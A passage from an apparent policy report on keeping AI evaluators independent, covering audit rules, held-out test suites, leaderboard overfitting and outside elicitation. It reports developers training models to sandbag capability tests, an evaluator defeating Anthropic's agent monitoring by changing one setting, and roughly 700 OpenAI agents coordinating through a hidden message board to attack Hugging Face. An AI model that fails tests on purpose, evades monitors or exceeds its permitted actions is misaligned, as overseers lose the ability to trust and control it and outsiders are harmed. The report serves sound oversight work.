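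A permanent team could be much better at attacking a plant than the attackers plants had previously found for themselves, who were often guards or police officers with little training in how to do it. The commission also required Wackenhut to keep the attackers' work separate from the guards'. But in September 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the arrangement raised questions about the attackers' independence. The following year Congress ordered the commission to mitigate conflicts of interest in the exercises.

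The accountability office was worried about the incentive but did not report that the attackers had held back. Firmer evidence of a spoiled test comes from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee where Wackenhut also supplied the guards. In June 2003, the guards defeated all four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted they would lose at least two. The Energy Department's inspector general found that two guards had seen the simulations beforehand, and concluded that the results were unreliable.

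The suspicion at Y-12 arose because officials could compare the result with a prediction. An AI company's red team could spoil a test in the same way if its firm had also built the safeguards it was attacking, because colleagues could share plans without meaning to cheat. In accounting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses this kind of conflict by barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they test.

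### What AI companies agreed to in 2026

After the heads of leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set out five conditions in an open letter dated September 18, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. They should use several evaluators with different views and expertise, and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should control their own reports, and companies should have only a limited time to request redactions for reasons such as security or privacy. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue. Evaluators should also have the same access as senior employees who do comparable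 work, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

These conditions address access, reporting and some of the payment problems. They leave selection to the company, though using several evaluators would make it harder to pick a single lenient one, and they contain no specific rule about future jobs. Geoffrey Hinton and many other academics signed the letter, but so did the heads of several organisations that test AI. These organisations could get more work, on better terms, if companies accepted the conditions.

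The Forum cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as one way to make such conditions routine. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, adopted it early, as did SecureBio and METR. METR used it for its risk report on four companies' internal models. A common standard makes it easier for evaluators to refuse bad terms. If only METR insists on the right to publish, a developer can hire a less demanding evaluator, but that is harder if every credible evaluator insists on it.

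On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced an arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the two companies would set up a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture can supply far more people than the small non-profits can, but it also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. On a strict reading of the Forum's first condition, this partnership would probably disqualify Accenture from evaluating Anthropic.

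Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions soon arose over publishing the findings of embedded evaluations, and they consider those tensions a threat to the evaluators' independence. They also criticise as vague Anthropic's promise in October of only "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks". The promise would be stronger if the evaluator or an arbitrator could decide how much access was enough.

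Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since promised to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date, they are to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance.

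The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House published them on December 3, which left each company four weeks to hire an auditor. A company with so little time will probably choose a firm it already knows.

### What the law requires

Governments have started to require outside checks or certify the people who do them, but developers still mostly choose who checks them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes several American schemes because developers would typically select and pay their verifiers.

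| Rule | Must developers use an outsider? | Who chooses the outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if they have signed the code, with exceptions | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for the largest developers | The developer |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months, for the largest developers | The developer, from licensed organisations |
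| Connecticut's pilot | No | The company, from up to five approved organisations |
| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an audit |

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the most relevant code for dangerous capability evaluations. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Appendix 3, a company that signs must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model in addition to its own tests. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is similar to widening a safety margin by an amount the developer judges appropriate.

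Illinois adopted its law in July 2026. It was the third state, after California and New York, to set safety and reporting duties for large AI developers, and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Its audit rules also cover access and publication (summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

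Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of AI companies. Financial independence may be hard to require when a developer hires its own auditor. The rule could bar an auditor that owns shares in the developer but allow one that hopes for next year's contract. The audit also covers only whether the developer complies with the law, which requires it to write and follow its own safety framework. An auditor could correctly find that a developer had complied even if the framework's thresholds were far too high.

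The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July, would go further by having the Department of Commerce license the verifiers. They would report to federal officials, so a developer could not keep a bad result to itself. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would have stopped developers from suing over unflattering reports, but it would also have protected careless verifiers.

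Connecticut has started smaller, with a pilot. According to a Connecticut General Assembly analysis (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations, and a policy institute will then evaluate the programme and make recommendations. A company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. If enough companies took part, Connecticut could randomly assign verifiers to some and let others choose their own. This would be the first test of the lesson from Gujarat on AI.

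#### Whether California's law passed

The legislative record shows that California's SB 813 passed, although AI Frontiers states that it failed. CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 813* (2026), lists it as Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 laws. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 9.

The confusion may come from how much the bill changed. Under an early version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

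The law gives a state agency until 2028 to write criteria for approving verifiers. A verifier must not depend on the company's management or operations, and the agency must have procedures for suspending verifiers with a serious conflict of interest. But the company may pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition would not have fixed the problems with the credit ratings or the Gujarat audits, because a firm that hopes for repeat business knows its client wants a favorable result even if the contract doesn't require one.

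Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from conducting certain audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared that states would end up with different rules.

### Taking the choice away from developers

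The Gujarat reform took both the selection and payment of auditors away from the plants. The common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would take both away from AI developers. Its administrator would choose among qualified bidders or rotate the work between them, and pay them as they completed each stage. The administrator would not need to see the findings. Evaluators could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto, and an oversight body would re-examine some evaluations at random, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

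A voluntary fund would leave developers with some of their power over evaluators. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, with an initial $130 million over six years, to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Trustees have to agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. They prefer the model of the American body that oversees company auditors, which collects fees by law and can sue companies that don't pay.

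Governments could also choose evaluators themselves without setting up a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a bank and appoint the reviewer itself, while the bank pays. A regulator could do the same with AI developers, starting with cases where a score was close to a threshold. But a government may have its own reasons to want a particular result, for instance because it is promoting the industry or is in a dispute with one company. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that approves evaluators from political shifts, and note that many successful accreditation bodies are not part of a government.

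Any of these plans would need enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat's auditors took standard measurements that many firms could take. But if only three teams can test a model's knowledge of virology well, and two of them have recently worked for the developer, a strict rule against such ties leaves only one, so the developer will know who is coming and the random draw will have no effect.

#### Cooling-off periods

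*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. An auditor who must wait before joining a developer has less reason to be lenient in the hope of a job there. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

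A waiting period does more harm when people move from developers to evaluators, because former employees often know the most about elicitation. If a company releases a model every two months, an engineer who has to wait two years will miss twelve models. A narrower rule could let people who leave Anthropic test OpenAI's models immediately, but not Anthropic's. They should sell any Anthropic shares first, because otherwise they would gain if a rival's model looked dangerous.

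#### Insurance

AI Frontiers proposes that governments require developers to buy liability insurance instead of hiring verifiers. If a test understates a model's risk, an insurer that relies on it will charge too little and lose money when the harm occurs, so insurers have a reason to want accurate tests. An insurer could hire its own testers, who would have to satisfy the insurer instead of the developer.

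Having insurers pay for evaluations works best for harms they can afford to cover. Suppose an attack on hospitals with the model's help would cause $50 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. If better tests show that the chance of an attack in a given year is 2% rather than 1%, the insurer's expected payout rises from $10 million to $20 million, while the expected damage rises from $500 million to $1 billion. The insurer has no reason to spend more than $10 million a year on those tests, even though they would reveal an additional $500 million of expected damage.

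Insurers also compete for customers, so a developer could look for the one that asks the fewest questions, though an insurer that asks too few will eventually lose money on claims. Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies, and want companies that sell AI to governments to have explicit cover. A legal duty to buy insurance would achieve little if policies excluded the catastrophes that the tests are about.

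#### Evaluators with opinions of their own

Removing the developer's influence doesn't make evaluators neutral. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the top companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. One of the lead outside investigators of the July security incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR pointed out that the investigation had ended by then. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to the work.

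Kalkar and colleagues cite research that warns of a "monoculture", in which evaluators and company staff share friends and ideas about which risks matter. Evaluators who expect a catastrophe may count a doubtful success as real, while those who think the fears are exaggerated may dismiss it. Evaluators may also favour dramatic findings because, as Leicht observed, these attract attention. A bias towards finding danger would counter any pressure to favour the developer, but the two are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

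The people with the fewest commercial ties to developers often have the strongest views about AI. Bringing in Accenture or the defence contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI for clients, may help because they are less likely to share the non-profits' outlook. But big contractors also tend to have more business that a developer could influence, and they may have less experience of getting a new model to show its full capabilities.

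Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have opinions but ask them to keep those opinions from deciding the result. They suggest borrowing a method from forensic science, where laboratories test their examiners with cases whose answers are known, preferably without the examiners knowing which cases are tests. An AI regulator could likewise slip positive controls into an evaluator's ordinary work and check whether the evaluator overstates or understates the known ability. This would catch a general bias in either direction, but probably not favouritism towards a particular developer.

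## Whether held-out test suites solve the problem

Even an independent evaluator can record a misleading score if the developer has seen the tasks. The developer could train its model to solve or fail them, or adjust the set-up until the score came out low. Evaluators can prevent much of this with a held-out suite, a set of tasks that they hide from the developer and keep out of the model's training.

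### How the procedure works

In 2024, METR wrote an example protocol for testing whether models can do serious harm by acting on their own. The people eliciting the model's capabilities practise on a development set and don't see the graded tasks until the end. As a starting point, METR suggests using its public tasks for development and its unpublished ones for the graded test. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls this split standard practice in machine learning.

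Suppose an outside evaluator writes 140 tasks for a larger version of the hospital test. It picks 40 at random as the development set, gives them to the developer with their solutions, and keeps the other 100 hidden. Because the split is random, both sets should be about equally hard and cover the same kinds of attack.

The developer's engineers then try to maximise the model's score on the 40 tasks by improving the prompts and scaffold, and perhaps by fine-tuning. To judge whether they have done enough, METR would ask whether another team could rapidly and predictably raise the score. If not, the engineers hand over the exact version of the model with its prompts, tools and time limits, and may not change any of it afterwards.

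The evaluator runs the frozen set-up on the hidden tasks. For each task, METR recommends a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. The evaluator may still correct obvious faults, such as a crash or a refusal, but not the model's genuine mistakes. The evaluator then averages the results. METR prefers this to using the best single result, partly because one memorised task could otherwise decide the verdict. METR wanted a small team to be able to do all this in around a month for a few million dollars.

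If the model solves many more of the development tasks than the hidden ones, say 70% against 40%, the engineers have probably fitted the set-up too closely to the development tasks, and the hidden score may understate what the model can do. In that case, METR suggests also testing a less closely fitted version, in case it does better.

### What secrecy prevents

Hidden tasks are most useful against a developer that trains its model to fail particular tasks, a tactic AISI also worries about. Suppose the model can do 60 of the 100 tasks in a test, but the developer has obtained copies of the tasks and trained it to give up on most of them, so it solves only 10. METR thinks ordinary elicitation would not undo this, because elicitation improves performance on a broad range of tasks rather than targeting the ones in the test. A developer that has never seen the graded tasks can't train its model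 to fail those tasks in particular.

A developer could still use the development set as a guide and train the model to do badly at a whole type of task, as the red team did with Oak in the auditing game. A hidden suite would not expose this, so evaluators who use hidden tasks still need to be able to train the model.

Keeping the test tasks secret also keeps their solutions from getting into the training data by accident. If the evaluator runs the hidden tasks only once, with a set-up fixed in advance, the developer can't try several protocols and report the lowest score.

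A developer that wants a low score may not need to know the tasks. METR gave this as its main reason for not treating secret tasks as a high priority. At the time, developers mostly trained models to be helpful assistants, not to work alone on long tasks, so a developer could get a low score just by leaving its model that way. Someone would have to check the elicitation even if the tasks were secret. This argument is weaker now that companies train and sell their models as agents, because a model's ordinary set-up may already elicit its abilities quite well. Still, a developer can hide a lot of ability by setting a small token budget, which requires no knowledge of the tasks.

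Hiding the tasks doesn't fix a badly placed threshold either. If safeguards are required at 50% and the model scores 42%, secrecy makes the 42% more trustworthy but doesn't show that 50% is the right threshold. METR expected most of the uncertainty in its protocol to be about where to set the threshold, not which side of it a model was on. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 usually did in AISI's evaluations.

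### How a hidden suite wears out

A model's score on 100 tasks estimates how it would do on all the tasks the author might have written. The estimate is off by some amount, depending on which tasks the author happened to include. Each time someone scores another set-up on the suite, there is another chance of a large error.

Call each request for a score a question. If the *k* questions are fixed in advance and the suite has *n* tasks, then with probability 1 − *d* every score is within

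√( ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*) )

of its true value. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, derive the bound behind this formula in two steps. For one set-up, the chance that the score is off by more than *e* is at most 2·exp(−2*e*²*n*). For *k* set-ups, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting the result equal to *d* and solving for *e* gives the formula.

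With 100 tasks and *d* = 0.05, every score is within about 14 percentage points of its true value for one question and 20 for a hundred. Asking a hundred questions therefore reduces accuracy surprisingly little, as long as nobody changes the questions in response to the answers. But even 14 points is a large margin, since a model that scores 40% could have a true score of 54%, above a threshold of 50%. (The formula is cautious; the usual margin of error for a score near 50% on 100 tasks is about 10 points.) To get within 5 points, an evaluator would need 738 tasks for one question and 1,659 for a hundred.

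The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool. If ten of the 100 hospital tasks are variations on one stolen password, they provide less evidence than ten different attacks would, and METR suggests giving less weight to tasks from the same family. When the margin of error includes the threshold, METR would have testers rerun all the tasks or treat the model as over the threshold. Rerunning the tasks averages out chance differences between the model's attempts, but only adding tasks can reduce the effect of which ones the author happened to write.

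#### Why it matters whether questions depend on earlier answers

A score on 100 tasks can take 101 values, from 0 to 100. If the developer sees each score before choosing the next set-up, it might submit any of 101 set-ups second and any of 10,201 third. The formula has to cover all of them, because any of them could happen to suit the hidden tasks. Counting every possible set-up as a separate question gives these margins for 100 tasks.

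| Number of questions | Fixed in advance | Chosen after seeing earlier scores | Chosen after seeing only "over" or "under" the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 points | 14 points | 14 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 48 points | 23 points |
| 100 | 20 points | No guarantee | 60 points |

These are worst cases, but a determined developer could seriously distort its score on hidden tasks. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on contests in which entrants predict hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that got more than half the labels right, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. The final entry scores well on the labels used for the leaderboard and no better than chance on any others. A developer that wanted a low score could do the reverse by making many small changes to its scaffold, keeping the ones that happened to lower the score on the hidden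 tasks, and combining them.

People can also fool themselves this way. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 hidden examples with random labels, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. Following a common routine, they picked the 500 variables that seemed most useful in the training data, after checking each against the hidden examples, and combined them into one predictor. The predictor appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the same hidden examples.

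#### Giving away less with each answer

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, called Thresholdout, limits what each answer reveals. In the hospital test, the developer would submit a set-up with its score on the development tasks. If the set-up's score on the hidden tasks was within, say, 4 points of that, the evaluator would return the development score, which the developer already knew. If the gap was larger, the evaluator would return the hidden score with random noise added and deduct one from a fixed budget. When the budget ran out, the evaluator would stop answering. In the experiment with random labels, this method correctly reported an accuracy of about 50%.

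Blum and Hardt's Ladder method releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so an attacker learns nothing from most submissions. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became badly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small.

The Ladder's rule suits dangerous capability tests because the reported score can only go up. A developer that kept adjusting its scaffold to find a lower score would see the same number every time. But an entrant with several accounts can evade some of this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator should therefore treat all teams at one company as a single entrant.

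Both methods were designed for much larger test sets, and with 100 tasks neither proof guarantees anything useful. By the formula in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem, guaranteeing accuracy to within 10 points over a hundred questions would take more than a million tasks, and nobody is going to write that many simulated attacks on hospitals. However, Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and looser settings worked in their experiment.

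A simpler option for evaluators with small suites is to report only whether the model is over the threshold, which reduces the margin for ten questions from 48 points to 23. If they also retire the suite the first time a model goes over, every later question follows an unbroken series of "under" answers. That series gives the developer nothing it could use to choose between set-ups, so the margin falls back to 17 points. SparseValidate, another method from Dwork and colleagues, works on this principle, giving only yes-or-no answers and stopping after a set number of yeses.

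Suites may last longer in practice than the worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 real entries to a contest on the website Kaggle and found little overfitting. They suggest that entrants who use the hidden data only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best already behave much as the Ladder would make them. But contest entrants lose when they overfit, because Kaggle bases the final ranking on data they have had no feedback on. A developer whose model scores below its true ability on a dangerous capability test loses nothing unless someone runs a second test.

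### FrontierMath and what "held-out" meant

This assumes that the tasks are hidden, and outsiders may not know whether they are. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, does not test dangerous capabilities, but its history shows how that assumption can fail.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced the maths benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch had agreed not to disclose this without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI gave permission only when it was about to announce its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that by then OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions.

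Epoch disclosed the funding at that time, but disclosed who owned the problems and who could see them only later, after complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. The contract would have allowed Epoch to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open.

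Epoch acknowledged in a reply, quoted in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. Epoch added that OpenAI's staff had publicly called the problems "strongly held out", and that there was a separate set OpenAI had not seen. In its fuller account, Epoch said it was still finalising that set, which would contain 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions.

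In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called Epoch's messages about the holdout muddled. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. Withholding only the solutions gives some protection in mathematics, because a company would have to solve very hard problems before it could train on the answers. It gives almost no protection against a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous capability test, because the developer needs only the task statement to train a model to fail.

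Epoch did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise. The damage came from keeping the arrangement secret, because readers of o3's score could not account for OpenAI's access. A sentence stating who had paid, who owned the problems and who could see the solutions would have let them do so.

#### What has changed since

Epoch AI is now more open about this. Its page for the hardest problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

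Epoch AI has also used its hidden problems to check for overfitting. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it did not (50%). Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting, since a model trained on the problems OpenAI had should have done better on them.

On a dangerous capability test, an evaluator should worry if a model does much worse on tasks its developer has seen than on held-out ones, because the developer may have trained the model to fail the tasks it had seen. With so few tasks, though, the gap could also come from chance or a difference in difficulty. The sampling formula allows an error of about 26 points for 28 tasks and 30 points for 20.

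The benchmark has little room left to measure improvement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had solved 87% of the problems in the lower tiers and 88% of those in the hardest.

Epoch AI's newer tests have no answers to leak. Its *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, with a computer program to check each proposed solution. The prompts are public. Epoch charges for access to the checking programs, which make up most of what remains private, but promises to offer that access uniformly and never exclusively to one customer. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the work. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) added another test, with 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

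Testers of dangerous capabilities can borrow part of this idea. Astra could not have memorised the two flaws it found, because nobody had known about them. But Epoch accepts that some of its open problems may have no solution of the required kind, so a model's failure to solve one is weak evidence about its ability. This is a serious drawback for a dangerous capability test, because its low scores are supposed to reassure people.

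### What the developer's servers record

Running a held-out test can reveal its tasks to the developer, even if the evaluator has kept them secret until then. A model whose weights are secret normally runs on the developer's computers, which receive the text of every task and everything the model reads and writes while working on it. In the hospital test, the evaluator might host the simulated network on its own machines, but the developer could reconstruct much of it from the model's commands and their output. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro, it typed the problems into the ChatGPT website because of trouble with the API. The secrecy of the 20 held-out problems has since depended partly on how OpenAI handles its records.

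Freezing the set-up limits the harm because by the time the developer could read the tasks, it can no longer change the model being graded. The leak therefore matters mainly for the next model. The evaluator could retire the tasks after each test, but if a company releases a model every two months, the evaluator would need 600 new hospital tasks a year for that company alone. It could still reuse the retired tasks on other companies' models, as long as the companies don't share their records.

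An easier solution is a no-logging promise, in which the developer agrees to delete the evaluator's prompts and the model's answers, or to keep them away from the people who train models. This should be a written contract with penalties, unlike OpenAI's verbal promise to Epoch. Breaking the contract would probably require the cooperation of several employees, any of whom might report it. But the evaluator can't see the developer's storage, so it has to trust the developer to comply.

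Developers also have a good reason to keep records, which is to catch misuse. Their monitoring is meant to detect things like a series of questions about breaking into hospitals. If a developer switches off logging for an evaluator's account, anyone who steals that account can use the model unobserved. One compromise is to encrypt the records and give the key to a third party, who would release it only to investigate an incident.

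The evaluator can test the promise indirectly. It randomly splits 100 tasks into two halves and runs only one on the current model, then runs both on the next model. A large difference between the next model's scores on the two halves, in either direction, would suggest that the developer had used the tasks it saw. But with 50 tasks in each half, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points could easily be chance.

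Secure enclaves would replace some of this trust with hardware. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't normally read it. The developer and the evaluator could each first check a signed statement from the chip that identifies the software running in the enclave. The developer would then load the model and the evaluator would load the tasks, without the evaluator receiving the weights or the developer seeing the tasks.

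An enclave is appealing because it protects both sides' secrets. But it is harder to use for a test that takes hours and involves many tools than for a list of questions, since every tool that handles the tasks has to be inside the enclave or under the evaluator's control. Researchers have also found ways to extract data from several enclave designs, and the developer would usually have physical possession of the machine. An enclave also can't improve elicitation, and may make it worse. If the scaffold crashes halfway through a task, the developer's engineers might recognise the fault immediately, but they aren't allowed to look at the transcript.

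### Checking a test that few people can see

Keeping a test private leaves fewer people to find its mistakes. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, and Epoch had announced the benchmark more than a year and a half earlier.

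Models ranked in much the same order on the corrected version, but Epoch found that scores were "higher across the board". An error that lowers every model's score equally does little harm to a benchmark that companies use to compare models. A dangerous capability test, however, compares each model with a fixed threshold. If 42 of 100 hidden tasks have wrong answers in the scoring key, a model that can do every task will score 58%, and one that can do 80% of them will score about 46%, below a 50% threshold that it should have exceeded.

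Openness would have helped, but evaluators can get many of its benefits without publishing the suite. They can show all the tasks to a few reviewers who promise to keep them secret, such as another evaluator or government specialists. Ideally, someone who did not write a task would solve it from the same instructions the model receives. AI can help too, as it did for Epoch, but an evaluator that pastes hidden tasks into the developer's own chatbot gives them to the developer. It could instead run a model with published weights on its own computers.

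Evaluators can also publish a sample of their tasks, as Epoch has done with 12 of its problems. If 42% of a suite is faulty, a random sample of 12 has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one faulty task, although someone still has to notice the fault. If only 5% is faulty, the chance is 46%. The sample has to be random because an author who chooses which tasks to show will naturally choose good ones. For biological weapons, even a small sample may be too dangerous to publish, which would leave only private review.

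A published sample also helps readers judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks, which matters as much as whether the answers are right. Once the evaluator retires the rest of the suite, it can publish any tasks that are safe to release so critics can check old verdicts. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the whole suite before the first test to show later that nobody has altered the tasks. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the tasks but would change if anyone edited one.

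The developer could also inspect the tasks after the graded run and challenge faulty ones. But it has little reason to report a task that the model failed because the scoring key was wrong, so an independent reviewer should examine the failed tasks with the same care.

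## Third-party elicitation with the developer's help

Hiding the tasks keeps the developer from tuning its model to them, but someone still has to elicit the model's best performance. Companies and evaluators have proposed or tried several ways for outsiders to do this while the developer supplies access, advice or both.

### Testing through an interface

In most outside tests, the model stays on the developer's computers and the evaluator sends it tasks through an API. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the access companies had given evaluators and proposes three levels of access, each adding to the one before.

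| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query several versions, including a helpful-only one, read the full reasoning and switch off safety filters | The model's standing instructions and tools, and brief statements about the company's own test results |
| 2 | Fine-tune it on their own data, change how it picks each word and see the probabilities behind its choices | How the company ran its own tests |
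| 3 | Read and alter its internal activity, and train it towards any goal they specify | How the company's scaffold works, with full test reports and transcripts |

In the hospital test, level 1 would let an outsider rule out refusals as the reason for a low score. Level 2 would add the fine-tuning that exposed the sandbagging models in the auditing game. Seeing the probabilities can also save time. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving the right one-word answer to a virology question. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 100 attempts to estimate that chance to within a couple of percentage points, while one who sees the probabilities needs only one attempt, provided the model answers without reasoning first.

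The levels mostly rank each kind of access by how much it reveals rather than how much it helps with elicitation. Evaluators get the developer's scaffold only at level 3, although a better scaffold can greatly raise a score, as Google's did in the buffer-overflow tests. A developer could probably give evaluators at level 1 most of that benefit by letting them run their tasks in its scaffold without seeing the code.

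Outside evaluators have been shorter on time than on access. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. METR allowed about a month for its 2024 procedure. In a week, a team can run existing tests and try some standard prompts, but it usually can't build a scaffold for the new model or repeat failed runs.

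As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no company that gave evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside test of a closed model with level 3 access. Some companies had allowed parts of level 2, such as fine-tuning, and Charnock and colleagues thought all of level 2 was clearly feasible. They relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had more time or access than they knew of. IAPS also concludes that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

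Even a developer that gives generous access chooses which version of the model to hand over and when, how many requests the evaluator can send per minute, and what advice its staff offer. In one evaluation, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. A yes-or-no statement like this is useful because the company can warn an evaluator whose score is far too low without revealing its methods, but the evaluator has to take the answer on trust.

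### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator could sit with the engineers who ran the hospital test, learn from them that the model does better with a file of notes, and read the log of everything they tried. In their later paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues list elicitation logs among the records a company might share. They also expect interviews to reveal unwritten knowledge, but warn that staff may censor themselves when an evaluator is present.

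Neither of METR's two visits in 2026 tested dangerous capabilities. During the three weeks at Anthropic in March, METR's evaluator attacked part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Changing one setting made the system misidentify an agent's activity, which made it much less likely to monitor that activity. METR thought this flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Inside knowledge may be just as useful for elicitation, but finding a flaw in a monitoring system is a different task from getting a model to perform at its best.

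A hacking test went badly wrong in July when about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an improvised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the terms of the visit.

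OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the visit. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free API credits.

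OpenAI's help improved as the work went on. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. It also switched off safety filters that were blocking their analysis and raised their limit on tokens per minute tenfold. Capability testers need similar practical help, and the episode suggests they should expect to ask for it more than once.

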